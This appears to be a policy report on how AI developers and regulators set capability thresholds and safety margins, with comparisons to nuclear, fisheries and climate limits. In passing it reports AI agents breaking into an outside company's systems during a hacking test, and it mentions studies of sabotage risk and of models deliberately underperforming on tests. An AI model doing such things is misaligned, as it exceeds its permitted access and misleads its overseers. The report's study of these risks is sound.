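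Because the frontier-connected threshold rises with the largest training run, a regulator using it would have examined GPT-4 but ignored Kimi K2.5, a much more capable model. If GPT-4 was the largest run in March 2023, the threshold was then about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, low enough to cover a model trained with Kimi K2.5's compute. If Grok 4 was the largest run in July 2025, the threshold had risen to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> by the time Kimi K2.5 appeared, and Kimi K2.5 was far below it.

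Regulators still have good reasons to watch the leading models. These models are the first to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones that no test yet covers, and a regulator can examine 15 models a year much more thoroughly than hundreds. Older capabilities may also become less dangerous as people learn to defend against them. The AI Act partly reflects this view. Its threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects the set of models with systemic risk to change as technology advances and society adapts.

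The largest training run does not always produce the most capable model. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about an eighth of Grok 4's total, yet scored slightly higher. GPT-5 would have exceeded a threshold of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> by only a third, which is well within the error of such estimates. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI also used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. If the threshold were tied to the largest run, one wasteful run could raise it and exempt more capable models.

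A falling threshold has the opposite weakness of covering many harmless models. Many models trained with 10<sup>22</sup> operations are harmless because their developers used older methods or built them for narrow purposes, but a regulator would have to deal with all of them. Eventually nobody could enforce the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that as efficiency improves and hardware gets cheaper, inspectors must monitor more and more computers, or monitor a large share from the start. *The Closing Window* describes the end point as a catastrophically dangerous model that someone can train on a single consumer graphics card.

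A rough calculation shows when that might happen. Suppose a card performs 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, or about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> a year. If a dangerous capability takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today and the requirement falls tenfold a year, then in about three and a half years one card could perform enough operations in a year to reach it. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the wait would be more than seven years. It could be longer if efficiency gains are smaller for small models, or shorter if AI systems take over more of the research.

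A threshold should fall if it is meant to mark a known danger, and rise if it is meant to choose which models regulators should examine for dangers they don't yet know about. A law with only one threshold therefore has to neglect one of these tasks.

### Computation spent when a model is used

Whichever way a threshold on training compute moves, it does not count the computation people spend when they use a model. A modest model that works on a problem for a long time can match a larger one that answers quickly, and larger token budgets have raised hacking scores considerably. If extra computation in use is worth k times as much training compute, the edge falls further:

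C*(t) = C<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−t/h</sup> / k

If k is between 5 and 20, the range that AISI cites for better elicitation, an edge of 10<sup>22</sup> operations falls to between 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>. This may overstate the change, because estimates based on recent reasoning models already include some of the benefit of longer thinking, and a regulator who divides by k would count that part twice.

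This computation costs money on every task, whereas a developer pays for training once. An attacker can afford it more easily for one valuable target than for thousands, and a company that runs a closed model can see who is using large amounts. The extra computation also doesn't always help. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 reached the 11th step about as efficiently as Claude Opus 4.6 and then stalled.

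The objection is therefore strongest for open-weight models used on tasks where a model can check its own work. Nobody has to report how long those models run, and the price of running them is falling. A regulator can find out how much compute was used to train such a model, but that figure will become a less and less reliable indicator of what a determined user can do with it.

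## What safety margins have developers used, and how did they hold up?

In 2023 Anthropic gave a number for its safety margin, but it withdrew the number 13 months later because its tests could not show that the margin was that large. Google DeepMind uses a trigger level that can move as models improve, but its framework does not specify how far the trigger is below the dangerous level. Since 2025 the leading developers have mostly relied on a different rule, adding safeguards once they can no longer rule out that a model is dangerous.

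### Anthropic's sixfold margin

Anthropic (2023) set a safety margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready.

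Anthropic measured how close a model was to the danger threshold in effective compute, which is roughly the compute a developer would have needed for the same model without any improvements in training methods. This measure counts better algorithms as well as larger training runs. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It aimed to make the tests trigger at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

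Suppose a model is just below the trigger level at one test. By the next test it has four times as much effective compute, which puts it at 4/6, or two thirds, of the danger line. Only a factor of 1.5 remains to cover the training that continues while the testers work and anything that users later add to the model. If b is the margin, r the increase between tests and u the factor for everything else, a safe margin needs

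b ≥ r × u

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved a model as much as five times the training compute would, far more than the allowance of 1.5 times. Anthropic's testers were supposed to use the best techniques they knew, so only newer techniques would count against the allowance, but a single one could use it up.

The factor of six was harder to turn into a test result. To test for autonomy, Anthropic planned to give the model tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. The model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and Anthropic would act if the model passed half the tasks. Anthropic called this 50% level conservative and said it put the margin into practice. But nobody can convert between a pass rate and a multiple of effective compute without predicting how the pass rate rises as models grow.

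If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test had triggered much too early, the company would write a new one and publish the change before resuming. If the model was already past the dangerous threshold, it would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. If Anthropic found that a released model could pass the tests, it would stop offering the model to new customers. It expected the safety margin to make withdrawing a model unnecessary in most cases.

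In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that, in one area, it had not designed its tests to establish a sixfold margin. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

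Those omissions could have mattered more than the size of the margin. On some of the tests that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, either method improved results as much as increasing training compute more than sixfold, so leaving it out would cancel the whole margin. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect the same month, dropped the number. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the margin should be. Version 2.0 instead required testers to match the effort they expected from attackers and estimate informally how further progress would affect the results.

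Anthropic also extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. But a longer interval requires a larger margin. If improvements to a finished model amount to a factor of 1.3 every three months, they amount to 1.3², or about 1.7, after six, which is more than the 1.5 that the old margin left over.

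Nobody knows whether Anthropic's sixfold margin was large enough, because no one has measured how much effective compute it takes to train a dangerous model.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind adopted a similar scheme in May 2024. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, with "an adequate safety buffer". By the formula above, a sixfold interval requires a safety margin of more than sixfold.

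The company calls the danger line a critical capability level and the trigger level an alert threshold. It designs each alert threshold to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so the distance between the two is mainly a drift allowance. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 20% on some test, scores rise by two points a month and assessments are four months apart. The alert threshold should then be 12%. If progress speeds up to three points a month, the company can lower the threshold to 8%, or keep it at 12% and test every two and a half months.

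Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) allows both responses, as the February 2025 version did. This is the clearest case of a developer's trigger level that can follow the moving edge. Version 3.1 was still the latest listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in July.

If a model reaches the alert threshold but Google DeepMind judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may also move the threshold the other way so that the margin "remains appropriate". The framework gives no number for either adjustment. It also doesn't fix the time between assessments, and the size of the allowance depends on that time. Google DeepMind makes a full assessment before it first releases a new model, and another if a later version is so much more capable that the earlier case for its safety may no longer hold.

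Gemini models have been reaching Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cybersecurity since 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro as having reached it but not the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking and also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to the Google document quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

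The alert came well before Google DeepMind saw a critical capability, so the margin worked as intended. But the alert now goes off for every new model, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Because models have almost solved the older challenges, the decision depends on the newer set and on expert judgement about how much a model would reduce the cost of a serious attack. The company has kept its cyber safeguards in place throughout, so the alert has had a practical effect.

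The record for biological and similar weapons is harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached that alert threshold, and Google DeepMind could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level until it did further analysis. The company then revised its framework to assess expected real-world harm more directly. Gemini 3 Pro, released later, did not reach the alert threshold, even though it did better on one set of biology tests and about the same on another. Because both the criterion and the model had changed, it is hard to tell from the two results whether the margin grew or shrank. The company kept the safeguards on for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

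The company makes all these judgements itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, finds the framework's latest version better than the previous one but still too dependent on internal judgement, with little external accountability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers independent external testing and examines whether the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms on them.

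### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

A developer that waits for proof of danger acts later than one that acts when it cannot rule danger out, and the difference grows as testers know less. In the earlier cyber example, the danger line was at 30% of the test tasks. Suppose testers know only that attackers can get 10 to 20 points more out of a model than the test does. A developer that waits for proof assumes the smallest gap, 10 points, and acts at a test score of 20%. One that acts when it cannot rule out danger assumes the largest gap, 20 points, and acts at 10%.

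The second rule sets a conservative threshold whose margin depends on what the testers know. If better research shows that the gap is at most 15 points, the trigger level rises to 15%. If attackers get new tools and the gap could now be as large as 25 points, the trigger level falls to 5%. Unlike a fixed sixfold margin, this threshold moves with the gap, as long as the testers keep their upper estimate up to date.

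The rule also has weaknesses. No test rules anything out completely, so the developer has to decide how much doubt to accept, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to accept more. If the tests are poor enough, the developer can never rule out danger, so every new model needs the safeguards.

Five decisions from 2025 and 2026 show how developers have used the rule.

| Date | Model | Danger | Finding | What followed |
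|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Biological and similar weapons | Anthropic could not rule it out | ASL-3 safeguards |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Biological and similar weapons | Google DeepMind could not rule it out at first | Further analysis ruled it out |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI had no definitive evidence | Safeguards for a High-capability model |
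| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated AI research | Anthropic ruled it out, with difficulty | A report on the risk of sabotage |
| August 2026 | Astra | Cyberattacks | OpenAI could not rule it out | Paused work, then confirmation in September |

Anthropic laid the groundwork when it revised its policy in 2024. Under the first version, it acted when a model passed a test. Version 2.0 required it to make an affirmative case that the model was far enough from the threshold, and failure to do so became a reason to act.

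That happened with Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, according to the model's system card, the safety report that Anthropic published at release. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. A third group, using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42%, and Anthropic released that model under the older safeguards, so the rule could still be used to distinguish between the two models.

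For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic switched on filters that block dangerous requests and answers about such weapons, with exemptions for trusted users, and tightened the security of the model's weights. It has kept protections at least that strong since. Eight days before activating them, however, it had narrowed the security requirement to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. That reasoning may well be right, but the change shows that a developer can keep a conservative threshold and still weaken the protections it requires.

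In June 2025, OpenAI announced extra safeguards because its models were approaching what it calls High capability in biology, according to its August 2026 statement on Astra. In August 2025, it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High. The model's system card describes this as a precaution and says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High. OpenAI then released the model with automated monitors that screen conversations about biology.

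Claude Opus 4.6 was a test of the rule in an area where a false alarm would have been expensive. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. According to the system card, the model had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so those tests could no longer help show that it was below the threshold. The decision depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought better software could enable the model to replace such a researcher within three months.

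On that basis, Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold. But in February 2026 it acknowledged that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible response to weak evidence because the precaution didn't depend on the survey being right. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the threshold with a more demanding one.

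OpenAI had stronger evidence with Astra. It reported in September that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

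On 7 August, before it had confirmed the finding, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. When OpenAI confirmed the finding in September, it planned a general release of the model but limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

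Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. But part of the delay came from an earlier two-week pause in some training, after OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems during a test. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

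The suspicion proved right in one of these cases and wrong in another. A conservative threshold should produce roughly this mix, because a developer whose suspicions were always confirmed would probably be acting too late. Two cases are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate, and in both, the developer that raised the suspicion also decided whether it was right.

### Why High and Critical are not two estimates of one edge

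The two levels in OpenAI's framework, High and Critical, describe different dangers, not a conservative and an optimistic threshold for the same danger. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit flaws that matter in practice, which would let criminals attack on a larger scale. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

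The required safeguards differ too. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it must also sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

Conservative and optimistic thresholds are two estimates of where a capability level begins, so they get closer as the evidence improves. If OpenAI could measure hacking ability perfectly, the two thresholds for Critical would coincide, but High and Critical would remain just as far apart. Each level therefore needs its own pair of thresholds. In August 2026, Astra was between the conservative and optimistic thresholds for Critical, and no one disputed that it was above High.

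A developer that treats High as an early warning for Critical could have too little time to prepare. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and Astra followed six months later. Six months is not enough warning if the next danger takes a year to prepare for. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework also has a lower set of levels, called tracked capability levels, for significant risks that appear before a model reaches a critical level. Like High, these levels mark a smaller danger, and the company has separate alert thresholds to warn that a model is approaching the larger one.

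The break-in suggests that OpenAI set its threshold for requiring safeguards during development too high. Agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents must have run on a model below the Critical level, because Astra, the first model OpenAI has classed as Critical, was not involved. The framework required safeguards for such a model before release but not during development.

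OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. Afterwards it began to require monitoring for all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was rated High, so in practice OpenAI had lowered the trigger for this safeguard by a whole category, from Critical to High. The incident shows that models can do harm during development well before they reach Critical. It does not prove that the Critical threshold is wrong, because the damage was far below the severe harm in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI says it will revise the framework to cover training and release together.

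### Arguments instead of tests and fixed safeguards

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin and stopped naming its tests in advance. It had found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Tests chosen long in advance might also miss new risks or trigger far too early. A policy tied to the automated tests would later have triggered too early for Claude Opus 4.6, classing it as able to replace a junior researcher when none of the employees surveyed thought it could. However, outsiders can repeat a test, unlike a survey of Anthropic's staff.

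Version 3.0, in February 2026, went further and dropped the lists of safeguards that each future safety level would require. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid", and version 3.4, in force since July 2026, calls instead for a "strong argument" that a model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. If a model could help people with basic scientific training make known biological weapons, the developer has to argue that individuals and small teams could not make them by using its products or stealing the weights. The developer will probably have to show that users can't reliably get around the model's restrictions.

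In principle this is a conservative standard, because the developer has to show that the model is safe, and doubt counts against release. But Anthropic recommends the strong argument for the whole industry and does not commit to meeting it alone. Its own firm plans are more modest. It will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections against biological weapons. It will also publish a risk report every three to six months, which must explain whether its models have crossed any of the thresholds and why their benefits justify the remaining risk.

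Version 3.0 also removed the central promise of the earlier policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a company that paused alone could fall behind less careful competitors and lose its influence on safety. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, expects some people to be upset at the loss of "hard commitments" but points out that the company could always revise its policy.

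Anthropic's other reason was that crossing a threshold in the old policy triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, find this a fair point in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They conclude that an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it would not keep.

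They also object that breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and that a report admitting high risk while defending a release will not have the same effect. They warn that other companies may weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic's as an excuse. They add that the new system depends largely on Anthropic's own reporting, since outside review is required only when a model is extremely capable and its public risk report leaves out important information.

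Later versions have both tightened and loosened this slightly. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review. In July, Anthropic began requiring that at least 200 employees see the complete report, rather than all staff with regular clearance.

Another drawback is that outsiders can no longer easily see when a threshold moves. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to publish a change before it could continue past a test that had triggered too early. Under a standard that requires a strong argument, the company could accept slightly weaker evidence each year without changing the policy's text. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. It would prefer independent bodies to judge the arguments, but for most models nobody outside the company has that authority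 yet.

### What the EU code requires, and how the frameworks score

The European Commission's code of practice is stricter about safety margins than the company policies, at least on paper. Signatories must define at least one risk tier that the model has not reached, and they must apply a safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The code suggests allowing for errors in the assessment by looking at how accurate similar assessments have been.

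Besides such errors and later progress, the margin has to allow for safeguards that fail. Neither Anthropic's sixfold margin nor Google DeepMind's alert thresholds were designed to do this. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests that used tricks to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra at least once. OpenAI has further layers of protection, such as filters and account monitoring, so the real figure should be lower.

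The code requires a safety margin appropriate for the risk but does not specify its size. A company that signed the code must therefore apply a margin even if its voluntary policy no longer mentions one. Companies have responded with separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and Anthropic has its own compliance framework.

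In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored only 52%. The scores are based on the written frameworks, not on what companies did, and they predate version 3 of Anthropic's framework and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's.

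One of the most common gaps was the lack of a numerical limit on acceptable risk. A safety margin is meant to keep the chance of crossing the danger line acceptably low, so however good its tests are, a developer can't work out how large its margin should be until someone decides what chance is acceptable.

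## How do other fields set limits when conditions drift?

Nuclear engineers set reactors to shut down automatically before conditions become dangerous, with a margin that allows for instrument drift. At each calibration, they check whether the instruments drifted more than expected. Fisheries scientists disagree about whether to adjust catch limits as the ocean changes or keep basing them on past conditions. The planetary boundaries are proposed limits on human pressure on the environment. They are set at the cautious end of the range in which scientists think danger begins, and they stay there even as the pressure grows.

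### Nuclear plants: an allowance for drift and a check on the allowance

A reactor's instruments trip, or start a protective action such as a shutdown, when a quantity like pressure passes a set value. The value at which they trip drifts as they age. American rules start from a safety limit, which protects the barriers that hold in radioactive material. Analysts then calculate a lower value, the analytical limit. If the protective action starts before the pressure reaches this limit, the pressure will stay within the safety limit. Technicians set the instrument to trip at the setpoint, which is lower still.

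The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an accepted method in the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), which endorses a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA). The rule is

setpoint ≤ analytical limit − allowance for drift and measurement error

The standard also requires engineers to have 95% confidence that their estimate of each random source of error covers at least 95% of cases. If they have too few data for that, they must choose an outer bound and document their reasons.

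Suppose an instrument measures pressures from 0 to 200 bar and the analytical limit is 170 bar. The manufacturer says the instrument drifts by up to 0.25% of its range, or 0.5 bar, every six months, and technicians calibrate it every 24 months. If it always drifts the same way, the drift over the four periods adds up to as much as 2 bar. If the drift in each period is independent, some of it cancels out, and engineers combine the four amounts as √(4 × 0.5²), which is 1 bar.

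The NRC and the industry long discussed which calculation to use. The 2018 standard advises using a large estimate for the margin and a small one for judging calibration results, because those are the cautious choices. An engineer following that advice would use 2 bar for the margin. If other independent errors come to 1.5 bar, the allowance is √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5 bar, and the setpoint can be no higher than 167.5 bar.

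At the next calibration, a technician finds that the instrument trips at 169 bar. That is below the analytical limit, but the trip point has moved by 1.5 bar. If the tolerance is 1 bar, the plant must check whether the instrument is working properly before returning it to service.

The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), an earlier draft of the guide, explains that the tolerance should be tight because a generous one would hide faulty instruments. The draft recommends a tolerance that covers 95% of the changes expected from a healthy instrument, so about one healthy instrument in 20 will prompt a needless check. The check applies to drift in either direction. An instrument that now trips at 166 bar is safer for the moment, but it isn't behaving as the engineers calculated, so they may have to repair it or correct the calculation. According to the NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence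 Support Documents*, the agency dropped this draft because the industry standard was about to change. The final guide kept the two-sided check.

Nuclear plants learned from experience that they needed a margin between an instrument's setpoint and the permitted limit. From 1976 to 1978 they filed an average of 258 reports a year about setpoints that had drifted beyond permitted limits, a tenth of all their event reports, according to the NRC's *Issue 3*. The preface to ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018) gives too small a margin as the most common reason. Some plants had set the instrument exactly at the limit.

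The NRC endorsed an ISA standard in 1986 and closed the issue. It had judged the danger to be very small, because most safety functions respond to several kinds of instrument and because pressure rises so fast in a serious accident that drift would delay a trip only briefly. It conceded that identical instruments in the same conditions may drift together, which makes a spare less useful than it seems. The agency never tried to quantify the risk, so we can tell from the record that plants needed larger margins, but not how much safety those margins added.

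The rule also depends on people applying it correctly. After plants introduced formal programmes, some found that the setpoints in their calibration procedures conflicted with their own engineering calculations. But the repeated checks produce a record of actual drift, which a plant can use to justify calibrating less often.

### Fisheries: should the limit follow the ocean?

Fisheries managers often aim for the maximum sustainable yield, the largest average catch that a stock of fish can support under prevailing conditions. They use reference points, such as the biomass (total weight of fish in the water) that produces this yield and the share of the stock that fishers may take each year. When the ocean changes, managers can keep the old reference points or recalculate them from recent data, and scientists call the recalculated ones "dynamic" reference points.

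Recalculating can loosen the limit just as a stock comes under stress. Szuwalski, Hollowed and colleagues (2023), in *Unintended consequences of climate-adaptive fisheries management targets*, demonstrated this with a simulated stock that grows each year by

growth = r × B × (1 − B/K)

where B is the biomass, r is the growth rate, here 0.25, and K is the carrying capacity, the biomass the stock would reach without fishing. Growth is fastest at half the carrying capacity, so that is the target biomass. In year 50 the researchers cut the carrying capacity from 1,000 units to 500. A manager who adapts lowers the target from 500 to 250, and one who doesn't keeps it at 500. Both allow fishers to take 12.5% of the stock a year at or above the target and less below it, and both stop fishing at a fifth of the target.

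Suppose 400 units of fish are left. The stock is depleted by the old target, so the rule cuts the harvest rate to about 9.4%, but it is plentiful by the new one, so fishers may take the full 12.5%. In the long run, the model's equations give a biomass of about 346 units and a yearly catch of 27 under the old target, compared with 250 and 31 under the new one. The old target leaves 38% more fish in the water but reduces the yearly catch by about 15%.

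Adapting the targets worked less well in a more realistic model of snow crab in the eastern Bering Sea, where fewer young crabs join the stock as the sea ice shrinks. Adapting them raised the average catch for 2030 to 2040 by 19%. From 2050, however, the old targets gave 10% higher catches and left 28% more crab in the sea.

Szuwalski and colleagues simulated 539 real stocks. About half, chosen at random, lost roughly half their carrying capacity in 2040, and the rest gained as much. Adapting the targets raised the overall catch by 3%, while keeping the old targets left 8% more fish. Nearly all of the difference came from the declining stocks, where adaptive targets raised the catch by 10% but left the stocks 34% smaller. The researchers imposed these changes in carrying capacity instead of forecasting them for each stock. They recommend keeping the old targets only as an initial default,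 since a country that badly needs food might accept smaller stocks for a larger catch.

The case for moving limits is stronger when a stock's growth rate falls. In the simple model, halving the growth rate r also halves the harvest rate that gives the largest sustainable catch, from 12.5% to 6.25%, so an adaptive limit would be stricter than a fixed one. A fleet that kept taking 12.5% would eventually wipe out the stock, unless the rule cut the rate as biomass fell.

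Something similar happened to Atlantic cod off Canada. Morgan and colleagues (2014) studied three stocks, and the New England Fishery Management Council summarises their results in *Key Literature Related to Dynamic Reference Points* (2026). Without fishing, the stocks could have grown by 20 to 30% a year in good periods, but two of them would have barely grown or would have shrunk in bad periods. Several common limits on the harvest rate don't account for how many young fish join the stock, and those limits generally became unsustainable in bad periods.

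But a drop in productivity doesn't always make the adaptive limit stricter. When Szuwalski and colleagues made crabs grow more slowly or die younger, the standard method recommended a higher harvest rate, because the catch is larger if crabs are caught before they die of something else. A manager therefore has to know what has changed in the stock before deciding whether to move the limit.

The fisheries scientist Jeremy Collie found changes in productivity in more than half of 84 American fish stocks, according to NEFMC's *Dynamic Reference Points State of Play* (2026). In simulations, fixed harvest rules gave about the same average catch as rules that followed productivity, but they could not hold the stock at its target when productivity was low. Collie, Bell and colleagues found in *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* that a moving rule does better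 when the change is strong and lasts for decades, and managers quickly adjust the harvest rate. A fixed rule does better when the change is small compared with year-to-year variation, or when managers are slow to respond.

Other simulations showed smaller benefits. A'mar and colleagues (2009) tested a moving rule for Alaskan pollock. It improved management only slightly, even though they gave it the correct model of the stock, which no real manager has. In *Incorporating Climate Change Effects in the Management Strategy Evaluation for Atlantic Tropical Tunas*, Correa, Urtizberea and colleagues (2025) see no strong evidence that climate-linked rules do better than ordinary ones, although they cite a study in which combining a moving reference point with a fixed one may have helped.

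The main danger is misreading the cause of a decline. If managers lower the target for a stock that is small because of overfishing, they make overfishing look like success. Klaer and colleagues (2015) ask in their title whether scientists who accept a shift in conditions are letting managers "off the hook". They propose scoring the evidence and accepting a shift only above a certain score. Turcotte and colleagues (2026) studied cod in the southern Gulf of St Lawrence, which collapsed in the 1990s and never recovered. They found that several standard methods, including dynamic ones, set the limit below the level at which the stock had already suffered serious harm.

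American guidance therefore asks for several kinds of evidence before managers move a reference point. The environment should have changed consistently, several fish stocks should have responded, and the old conditions should be unlikely to return. Evidence that the stock did not respond when fishing changed also helps. Scientists disagree about whether managers must also understand the mechanism. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, which manages fishing in international waters, requires them to, while a 2024 workshop in New England considered it preferable but unnecessary.

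As conditions have changed, some fishery managers have revised their targets and others have mostly kept them. In 2018 Australian managers revised the targets for jackass morwong, a fish, which allowed higher harvest rates on a less productive stock and led to heated debate. The international body that manages jack mackerel in the South Pacific kept its targets close to the old ones to give a depleted stock a better chance of rebuilding. Some American fishery councils have recalculated limits from recent data, but the New England Fishery Management Council (NEFMC) reports that only Pacific sardine has a rule tied explicitly to the climate.

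### Planetary boundaries: a fixed limit at the safe end of the uncertainty

*A safe operating space for humanity* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009) proposes limits for nine environmental processes, including climate change, biodiversity loss and freshwater use. Its baseline is the Holocene, the stable period of more than 10,000 years in which people developed farming and cities.

The climate boundary shows how they chose the numbers. Evidence from the distant past suggested that the planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell below about 450 parts per million, give or take 100. The danger might therefore begin anywhere from 350 to 550, a range they called the zone of uncertainty. They put the boundary at 350, the safe end of that range, when the air already contained 387.

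They chose the safe end because nobody can locate such a threshold exactly and crossing it could do irreversible damage. Steffen, Richardson and colleagues (2015), in *Planetary boundaries*, added that setting the boundary short of the threshold gives society time to react to warning signs. In AI terms, 350 ppm is a conservative threshold and the far end of the zone is an optimistic one.

Scientists have revised the zone in response to better evidence, but they have not raised the carbon dioxide boundary to accommodate rising emissions. The 2015 revision narrowed the zone to between 350 and 450 and left the boundary at 350. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson and colleagues, 2023) kept it there, although carbon dioxide had reached 417. Scientists have moved other boundaries to correct them. For example, they raised the nitrogen limit from a first guess of 35 million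 tonnes a year to 62 million in 2015.

Humanity has not stayed within the boundaries. The researchers counted three as crossed in 2009, four in 2015 and six in 2023. Part of that increase comes from new measures, such as a different way of assessing freshwater, so the count overstates how fast conditions worsened. No regulator enforces the boundaries as a set, so it is hard to judge how well the rule would work if enforced.

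A main criticism is that many of the boundaries mark no known threshold. Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist (2012), in *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis*, argued that six of the nine processes have no global tipping point. Nitrogen runoff, for instance, damages particular lakes and coasts, while nitrogen fertiliser feeds billions of people. They concluded that a single global limit on such a process is arbitrary. The framework's proponents accept that some of the processes lack a known global threshold, but argue that these processes still weaken the planet's ability to withstand other changes. That is a good reason to limit nitrogen, but it does not determine where the limit should be. The criticism is much weaker for climate change, where there is physical evidence of thresholds.

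### Whether drift can be measured and reversed, and who causes it

A technician can measure an instrument's drift directly, so a reactor's margin can be small, about 1.5% of the analytical limit in the example above. Fisheries scientists have to infer a change in productivity from surveys and catches, and warming can shrink a stock in much the same way as overfishing does. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide very precisely, but the only direct way to find the level at which an ice sheet collapses is to let it collapse. The 2009 climate boundary was 22% below the central estimate of the threshold.

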